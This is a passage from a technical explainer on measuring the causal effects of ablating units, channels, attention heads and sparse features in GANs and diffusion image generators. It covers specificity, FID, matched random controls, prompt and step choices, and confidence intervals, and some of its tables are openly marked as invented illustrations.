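where $J$ is the number of classes in the comparison. The table gives invented values for a living-room generator, with 20 units ablated each time.

| Units ablated | Sofa | Painting | Window | Wall | Specificity for the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa units, ranking A | 60% | 6% | 7% | 5% | 54 points |
| Sofa units, ranking B | 62% | 48% | 55% | 47% | 12 points |
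| Painting units | 4% | 85% | 32% | 9% | 70 points |
| Window units | 5% | 34% | 70% | 9% | 54 points |
| Random units | 6% | 7% | 6% | 5% | 0 points (for sofas) |

Ranking B removes slightly more sofa than ranking A, but it changes about half of everything to do so. The painting units have the highest specificity even though they also remove a third of the windows, so the full row should be reported alongside the specificity. Very rare classes give noisy losses, so the experimenter can leave out any that cover less than, say, 1% of the untouched images.

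Because $\ell_j$ follows each pixel, it also catches exchanges that leave a class's total area unchanged.

The labels that replace "sofa" are also informative. If most of the pixels became "armchair", the label has probably switched. Wall and floor are the labels one would expect if the sofa were gone. A scatter of unlikely labels such as "sky" suggests that the segmenter is mislabeling the image, as it did with the WGAN-GP bedrooms.

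### Image quality and the artefact units

The best example of a controlled ablation in *GAN Dissection* concerns visual artefacts rather than objects. Bau and colleagues looked at the ten images that most activated each of the 512 units at layer4, and in about ten minutes identified 20 units associated with obvious artefacts. They then generated 10,000 images with high activity in these units and compared them with 50,000 real images.

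| Images | FID | People who preferred them to the originals |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 43.16 | |
| 20 artefact units ablated | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units ablated | 43.17 | 49.9% |

These figures come from *GAN Dissection*. *On the Units of GANs*, the later record of a talk, reports an FID of 52.87 for the untouched images, 32.11 without the artefact units (preferred 79.0% of the time) and 52.27 without random units (preferred 50.8% of the time). The relative improvement in FID from removing the artefact units is similar, at 37% in the first paper and 39% in the second, but the numbers from the two versions are not interchangeable.

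Besides having a random baseline, the design uses two outcomes that don't depend on the segmenter, which object-removal studies can copy. However, the selected images were likely to have the worst artefacts, so the improvement should be smaller for ordinary images.

The team also tried to find the faulty units automatically. For each unit, they generated 200,000 images, kept the 10,000 that activated it most, and computed the FID of that subset. Of the 20 units with the worst scores, 10 were among the 20 that people had flagged, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. Relying on the score alone would have missed the other 10 flagged units, which is a reason to look at the images as well.

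FID is harder to interpret when the ablation is meant to remove an object. Most photographs of living rooms contain a sofa, so even a realistic set of rooms without sofas would get a worse score. A fairer comparison uses only real photographs without sofas, and takes unablated generated images without sofas as the baseline. FID also tends to be higher for smaller samples, so both generated sets need the same number of images. Alternatively, people can compare each image before and after ablation with the sofa's region covered, which tests whether the ablation damaged the rest of the room.

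### Random units of the same size

In the artefact experiment, the random units were probably less active than the chosen ones, because the team had selected images in which the chosen units were highly active. This hardly weakens the result, since a larger disturbance would not normally improve an image. In experiments on objects, however, a larger disturbance is a serious alternative explanation, so the random units should be as active as the chosen ones.

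The match should use activations at cells that contain the object, because units with the same average over all cells can differ greatly there. Suppose each sofa unit has the value 5 on sofas, which fill a tenth of the cells, and 0 elsewhere. Its average is 0.5, the same as a unit with a steady value of 0.5. But at a sofa cell, ablating 20 sofa units removes 20 × 5² = 500 from the layer's sum of squares, while ablating 20 steady units removes only 5. If the units are matched at the object's cells, ablating either set also disturbs pixel normalisation there by a similar amount.

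The control units should not match the object, so the experimenter would first exclude any with an IoU above 0.05 for sofas. If too few units with large values remain, the experimenter can instead add a random change to all the units at the sofa cells, scaled to the same total size as the ablation's change. If this random change removes 25% of the sofa area and the ablation removes 60%, a disturbance of that size could account for up to 25 of the 60 points, and only the other 35 are evidence that the chosen units control sofas.

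## Applying the measure to StyleGAN and diffusion models

The definition so far assumes a Progressive GAN, which turns one latent vector into an image in a single pass. StyleGAN generators have additional random inputs and a separate set of controls for their channels, while diffusion models usually take several passes and follow a text prompt. The effect is still a difference between two runs that differ only in the intervention, but the experimenter has to decide again what counts as a unit, what to average over and what to hold fixed.

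### StyleGAN and its style channels

*A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2022) describes how StyleGAN differs from a Progressive GAN. StyleGAN's first grid is the same learned constant for every image. A small network turns the latent vector $z$ into a second vector $w$, which influences the layers at every scale. The generator also adds random noise to each position of its feature maps, which varies the fine detail. A paired comparison therefore has to use the same noise and the same $z$ in both runs.

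In StyleGAN2, a later version, each layer converts $w$ into one number per channel. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) studied these numbers, known as style channels. Each one scales a whole feature map before a convolution. A generator of 1024×1024 images has 9,088 style channels, of which 6,048 act on the main feature maps and 3,040 on the layers that produce colours.

A style channel has one value for the whole image. Setting it to zero removes its feature map from that convolution at every position, much like ablating a unit across the whole image, but it cannot be used to insert an object at a single cell. Because the value is a multiplier, zero may be far from its usual range, and its average over many latent vectors is often a better "off" value. StyleGAN2 also rescales the weights of each convolution after applying the styles, so setting one channel to zero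 increases the influence of the others, as it does with pixel normalisation.

### How StyleSpace finds its channels

To find channels that act on one region, Wu and colleagues compute how strongly each part of the image responds to a tiny change in a style channel. They do this on a 32×32 grid and keep the most responsive cells, as many as the class covers. The score for channel $u$ and class $c$ is

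$$\mathrm{OC}_{u,c} = \frac{|G_u \cap M_c|}{|M_c|^2}$$

where $G_u$ is the set of responsive cells and $M_c$ is the set of cells that the class covers. The square favours small regions. If a bed covers 400 cells and 300 of the 400 most responsive cells are on it, the score is 300/400², or 0.002. If a pillow covers 20 cells and 12 of the 20 most responsive cells are on it, the score is 12/20², or 0.03. The channel counts as a pillow channel for that image, although its overlap with the bed is proportionally larger.

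Wu and colleagues repeat this for 1,000 images. They call a channel locally active if the same class ranks first in most of the images and the next most frequent class ranks first at most half as often. In a generator of faces, 1,871 of the 6,048 channels were locally active, compared with 421 of 5,376 in a generator of bedrooms.

This criterion is closer to the average causal effect than IoU is, because the gradient measures a response to an intervention. But it measures whether pixels change, while the average causal effect measures whether the object appears or disappears. A channel that turns a red bedspread blue can score highly for beds without changing the area of bed. The gradient also reflects only a tiny change to the channel. Wu and colleagues judged that between 4 and 10 of the ten most localised channels in each region of the face controlled something meaningful.

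Their second criterion finds channels for an attribute such as grey hair. For each example image, they measure how many standard deviations a channel is from its average over all images. They divide the absolute value of the mean deviation by the spread of the deviations across the examples. A channel that averages 3 standard deviations above its overall average in grey-haired portraits, with a spread of 0.5, scores 6. This score measures association and has the same weakness as IoU, because $w$ sets all the channels at once.

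To check the results, they changed each of the 30 top-ranked channels for each of 26 attributes and looked at the images. They found at least one controlling channel for 16 attributes, and for 14 of these, the top-ranked channel controlled the attribute. Association was therefore a good guide here, though the check relied on human judgment of the images and did not measure an average effect.

To compare their method with other editing methods, they adjusted each one until a classifier's score for the target attribute had changed by the same amount, then measured the changes in other attributes. Without this adjustment, an edit that barely changes the image can look very specific. The same adjustment would make it easier to compare the specificity of two sets of ablated units.

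### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model is trained to predict the random noise that its developers have added to photographs. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise, then repeatedly predicts the noise and removes part of it, using the same network for a set number of steps. Many models do this on a compressed version of the image, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. A text encoder converts the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word. In models like those *TRACE* (2025) describes, cross-attention layers combine these vectors with the developing image at each step.

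### Adding the prompt, the noise and the step

Let $q$ be a prompt from a chosen set $Q$, let $\epsilon$ stand for all the random numbers in a run, and let $T$ be the steps at which the experimenter intervenes. The average causal effect of units $U$ on class $c$ becomes

$$\delta_{U\to c}(Q,T) = \mathbb{E}_{q\in Q,\,\epsilon}\Big[s_c\big(x(q,\epsilon;\ r_{U,t}=k_t,\ t\in T)\big) - s_c\big(x(q,\epsilon;\ r_{U,t}=a_t,\ t\in T)\big)\Big]$$

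Here $x$ is the finished image, $s_c$ is the share of it that the class covers, $r_{U,t}$ denotes the units' values at step $t$, and $k_t$ and $a_t$ are the "on" and "off" values. The "on" and "off" values vary with $t$ because a unit's typical activity can change greatly as the image emerges from the noise.

The effect depends heavily on $Q$. The table shows invented results for one set of chair units.

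| Prompts | Chair area, units off | Untouched | Units on | Average causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a chair ("a chair by a window") | 4% | 20% | 22% | 18 points |
| Suggest chairs ("a dining room") | 9% | 12% | 18% | 9 points |
| Have nothing to do with chairs ("a beach") | 0% | 0% | 5% | 5 points |

Nearly all of the effect comes from removal when the prompts name a chair, and all of it comes from insertion with beach prompts, since there are no chairs to remove. The average effect is 10.7 points for an equal mix of the three kinds of prompt, but 15.8 points when 80% of the prompts name a chair and each of the other two kinds makes up 10%. A single average is therefore hard to interpret unless the prompts are published with it, and it is more useful to report the effect separately for each kind of prompt.

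The choice of steps at which to intervene can matter just as much. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) suppressed features for "cat" in FLUX.1 [schnell], a model that makes an image in four steps. Suppressing them in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of the images, while suppressing them equally strongly in the last two removed it from none. These features belonged to the part of the model that processes the text, so other units may matter in the later steps. An early intervention also changes the input to every later step, so the effects of intervening at single steps may not add up to the effect of intervening at all of them.

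Many diffusion models use guidance, which runs the network with and without the prompt at each step and amplifies the difference between the two predictions. If $e_q$ is the prediction with the prompt and $e_0$ the one without, the model uses $e_0 + g(e_q - e_0)$. If an ablation changes $e_q$ by $\Delta$ and is applied only in the run with the prompt, the result changes by $g\Delta$, or $4.5\Delta$ at the common setting $g = 4.5$. Ablating in both runs changes the result by $\Delta$ if it changes both predictions equally. Researchers should therefore report which runs they altered.

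To keep runs paired, the experimenter should reuse the same starting noise. Some samplers also add noise at every step, and that noise must match across runs too. Setting the same random seed usually achieves this, but it can fail if the intervention code draws its own random numbers or the batch size changes. The experimenter can test the pairing by running the intervention code with every unit left at its normal value and checking that the image matches the one generated without that code.

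### What can serve as a unit

| Unit | What the experimenter overwrites |
|---|---|
| Channel | A grid of values at each step |
| Attention head | The head's output at each position and step |
| Sparse feature | One feature's strength at each position and step |
| Parameter | One fixed weight, which the network uses for every prompt and at every step |

*Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (Wang, Fan and Pan, 2026) gives the best example of ranking heads by measured effect, though in a small model. Wang, Fan and Pan trained diffusion models from scratch to draw two coloured shapes in a stated arrangement, such as a red square above a blue circle. For each cross-attention head, they then removed its contribution from the words for the arrangement or the shapes. Doing this to one head lowered arrangement accuracy from 67% to 33%, and doing it to another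 lowered shape accuracy from 90% to 76%. The other heads had little effect.

This is close to a removal effect for each head, but the outcome is whether the shape is correct, rather than area. The accuracy of 76% means that most shapes were still correct without the most important head. The text may reach the image by another route, which ablating heads one at a time would not reveal. The arrangement head is active from the first step, but the shape head is active mainly from steps 4 to 8 of about 14, so an experiment limited to the first few steps could miss the shape head's effect.

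Work on larger models more often tests a whole group of attention heads. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) pushes the outputs of highly ranked heads in FLUX in a chosen direction to restore omitted objects. In 100 images with a missing object, pushing the outputs at the word for that object made it appear in 70%. In control experiments, random directions helped only slightly, and pushing the lowest-ranked heads hardly helped at all. These results are evidence that the group can insert objects, but they don't give an effect for any single head.

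### Parameters: *Cones* and its successors

An early search for "concept neurons" in diffusion models looked at parameters. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Cones*, wanted Stable Diffusion 1.4 to draw a particular subject, such as one person's cat, from a few photographs. They defined a loss $L$ that is low when the model reproduces the subject and still draws other things normally. They then selected attention parameters $\theta$ for which

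$$\theta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} > 0$$

added up over several values of $\theta$ as it shrinks towards zero. A positive product means that shrinking the parameter slightly lowers the loss, so the model reproduces the subject better.

Setting these parameters to zero therefore makes the subject appear, turning a generic cat into a specific one. Their removal effect on the subject is negative, the opposite of what "concept neuron" suggests. The criterion also doesn't measure activations, which differ from image to image, and the main evidence is a set of pictures. It is more a method of customising a model than of finding the units that generate cats.

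In *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024) used the same kind of product, a parameter times its gradient, with other objectives to look for parameters that support an object and parameters that suppress it. They first ablated small random sets of parameters 1,000 times and found that the predicted changes in their objective correlated well with the actual changes. This supports the linear approximation for random sets, but it is more likely to fail for extreme sets, which are the ones that matter.

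They then ablated the 0.1% of parameters with the highest scores for each of ten objects and generated 500 images per object. For four of the ten objects, the table shows how often a classifier recognised the object.

| Object | Before | After ablating its top parameters | Average for the other nine objects, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain saw | 69.0% | 0.0% | 79.2% → 69.2% |
| Church | 76.2% | 1.6% | 78.4% → 73.5% |
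| Garbage truck | 85.6% | 3.8% | 77.4% → 63.7% |
| Golf ball | 95.8% | 4.2% | 76.2% → 73.3% |

These removal effects are large, though the losses among other objects are not trivial. Ablating the parameters with the most negative scores instead raised recognition, from 7.2% to 27.6% for cassette players and from 69.0% to 98.2% for chain saws. A ranking that covers only units that produce an object would miss the units that suppress it.

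In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Diffusion Models*, Roy (2025) ablated seven groups of layers in a diffusion model of faces and measured how much worse it predicted the noise. Removing the middle layers raised the error by 153.8%, and removing the early encoder layers raised it by 23.5%. The abstract gives a different range, from 25.6% to 128.3%. These results cannot rank units by their control of an object class, because Roy removed whole groups of layers and measured overall denoising error. A group could greatly affect that error without controlling any particular object. Roy notes that claims about single heads would require ablating single heads.

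### Sparse features in SDXL-Turbo

A channel in a diffusion model may respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers use sparse autoencoders to extract features, as they do with language models. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, compared ways of choosing these features for 20 objects in SDXL-Turbo. ESSI, Baker's method, uses SAM 3 to mark the object's region. It ranks features by their share of the total activity in that region, compared with their share in the regions of other objects. It then takes the smallest set that lets a simple classifier tell the object from the background almost as well as all the features do.

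This ranking is an association score. SAeUron, an earlier method in the comparison, also ranks features by activity but sets the number of features and the edit strength by generating images and checking whether the object is gone. Neither method measures the effect of each feature separately.

Baker tested removal on 1,000 prompts that combined each object with 50 artistic styles, and used the same seed to generate images with and without the edit. For insertion, Baker took a picture of a different object and added the features inside that object's outline. The table gives the results with the strength chosen by a search over generated images.

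| Method | Target object no longer recognised | Other objects still recognised | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESSI | 82.7% | 99.5% | 2.64 |
| Adaptive thresholding | 69.4% | 99.6% | 2.52 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 61.5% | 99.3% | 1.88 |
| SAeUron | 93.7% | 98.3% | 2.48 |

SAeUron is best at removal and ESSI at insertion, which is another reason to report the two effects separately. The insertion score is the average change in the classifier's score for the new object, divided by the average change for the other 19 objects. Both averages use absolute changes, so an edit that made the new object less likely could also score well. The removal figure also counts images in which the classifier missed the object before the edit. This matters little here, because the classifier recognised more than 98% of the untargeted objects after the edits.

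ESSI's main advantage is that it needs less computation than SAeUron. Choosing its features takes about 9,000 times less computation than SAeUron's search in a version that also sets the strength without generating images. That version's removal rate is 67.6%. With the searched strength in the table, ESSI needs about an eighth of SAeUron's computation.

Baker subtracts only the chosen features' contribution from a layer's original values, which leaves the rest of the layer intact. Many other experiments with sparse features pass the values through an autoencoder, which reproduces them imperfectly and so alters the image before any feature changes.

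### DifFRACT: features scaled at every position and step

DifFRACT is a method for tracing how features in a diffusion model influence one another. FLUX.1 has separate streams of values for text and image in its first 19 blocks. For each stream in the first 16 blocks, Mazur and colleagues trained a transcoder, a network that imitates one part of the block using 49,152 features, few of them active at once. To intervene, they multiplied a feature's activation by a number $\alpha$ at every position and, unless stated otherwise, at every step, and judged the finished image.

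An ordinary ablation would use $\alpha = 0$, but most of the experiments used values between −15 and −80. A transcoder feature is never negative in normal operation, but at $\alpha = -80$ a feature with an activation of 2 becomes −160, far from anything the later layers normally receive. The results therefore show the effect of making a feature strongly negative, which can be much larger than the effect of removing it. In a test that moved objects from left to right, a strength of 10 worked well, but a strength of 30 degraded 59 of 80 images beyond recognition.

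In an exploratory search for candidates, Mazur and colleagues looked through about 2,000 of nearly 1.6 million features, either by browsing or by comparing prompts. For each promising feature, they built an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each earlier feature contributes to that feature's activation. They built about 150 of these graphs and kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the test later succeeded. Each graph explains only the activation of one feature, so evidence of an effect on the image has to come from the intervention.

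Annotators then compared the images with and without the intervention, not knowing which intervention had been used. They labelled 4,099 items across ten experiments. Five experiments had three annotators, who agreed well (Cohen's kappa between 0.71 and 0.80), and the other five had one. The table shows the tests in which an animal was supposed to vanish or appear, each run on 12 prompts with three seeds.

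| Features changed | $\alpha$ | Outcome | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, first two steps | −30 | Cat removed | 72.2% |
| Cat, last two steps | −30 | Cat removed | 0% |
| Cat, all steps | −60 | Cat removed | 88.9% |
| Dog | −60 | Dog becomes cat | 2.8% |
| Feature that suppresses cats | −60 | Dog becomes cat | 0% |
| Dog and the suppressing feature together | −20 and −30 | Dog becomes cat | 36.1% |

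The last three rows show a joint effect that single ablations miss. The feature that suppresses cats is active on the word "dog", and inverting it has no visible effect unless the dog features are also weakened. The joint test used lower strengths than the single tests, so the comparison does not completely isolate the second feature.

A vision-language model also labelled the images from all ten experiments. Its labels matched the annotators' on 94% of the images in the test of early and late steps, but on only 49% in a test with baseball bats. In the bat test, the annotators labelled 87.5% of the images as still having the shape of a bat but no longer being recognisable as one, while the model gave that label to 37.5%.

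### Choosing features by graph or by activity

Mazur and colleagues also compared ways of ranking features, using prompts for objects that the model tends to draw in red but that the prompt gives an unusual colour, such as a white stop sign. Every edit suppressed one feature for red, and most added three more features, chosen in different ways. One annotator judged 240 images per method, from eight prompts with 30 seeds each.

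| How they chose the three extra features | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| No edit at all | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| None, only the red feature | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Most active compared with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| From the attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

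The graph clearly beat two of the activity rankings, but its lead of 5.4 points over features active together with the red one was not statistically significant. Mazur and colleagues had fixed the graph's features in advance, but three of the eight prompts came from their earlier test of the same features. On two other models, with a vision-language model as the only judge, the graph's lead was larger, at 81.9% to 62.7% on FLUX.1 [dev] and 65.7% to 41.4% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

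The claim that the graph's features damage fewer objects is weaker than the table suggests. These features destroyed the object in about 33 of the 240 images, and 30 of those came from a single prompt, for a blue strawberry. The gap between the last two rows is also only 2.5 points in the vision-language model's ratings, compared with 7.9 in the annotator's.

The rates describe features that people picked in an exploratory search because they looked promising, so the rates do not show how a typical feature behaves or whether some other feature has a larger effect on cats. Measuring this directly by testing each of the 1.6 million features on 36 images would take about 57 million images, or almost two years at one image a second.

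Another gap is that the colour test compares an image from the unmodified model with an edited image that also contains the transcoder's errors. The right baseline would use the transcoder with $\alpha = 1$. As a control, suppressing two features that the graph ranked low left all 85 images unchanged, which suggests that these errors are small, at least in one block.

### Error bars

Baker, Nguyen and colleagues, and Mazur and colleagues report their main results as averages or percentages without confidence intervals. Mazur and colleagues do plot error bars for the structure of their graphs, but these show the spread between graphs, not the uncertainty of an effect on images.

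A reader can calculate rough 95% intervals for some results. The drop of 74.6 points for churches, with 500 images before and after, has an interval of about 70.7 to 78.5 points if the images are independent. The 72.2% for removed cats is 26 of 36 images, which gives an interval of 56% to 84%. Even zero out of 36 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. Baker's comparison used one seed and 20 objects. If the gap between two methods had a standard deviation of 20 points across objects, the standard error of the average gap would be 4.5 points. SAeUron's lead over ESSI in removal would then be convincing with searched strengths (11.0 points) but not with automatic ones (4.6 points).

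These intervals are probably too narrow where several images share a prompt, as the blue strawberry shows. With $m$ prompts and $n$ images for each, the standard error of the average effect is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{mn}}$$

where $\sigma_b$ is the spread of the true effect between prompts and $\sigma_w$ is the spread between images with the same prompt. Suppose these are 30 and 35 points.

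| Prompts | Images per prompt | Total images | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30 | 240 | 10.8 points |
| 12 | 3 | 36 | 10.4 points |
| 36 | 1 | 36 | 7.7 points |
| 240 | 1 | 240 | 3.0 points |

The first row takes almost seven times as many images as the second and is slightly less precise. An experimenter who wants an average over a kind of prompt should therefore write many prompts and use each once or twice. Repeating a prompt with many seeds is worthwhile only when the experimenter is studying that particular prompt.

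A ranking also needs a test on fresh prompts. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* uses a design that would also work for image generators. It ranked the 144 heads of GPT-2 small on one set of inputs and measured them again on another, and the two rankings correlated at 0.974. It then compared the top five heads with 1,000 random sets, and with 1,000 more drawn from the same layers as those five. For a diffusion model, the random sets should be drawn from the same layers as the top-ranked units and changed at the same steps, with the same noise.
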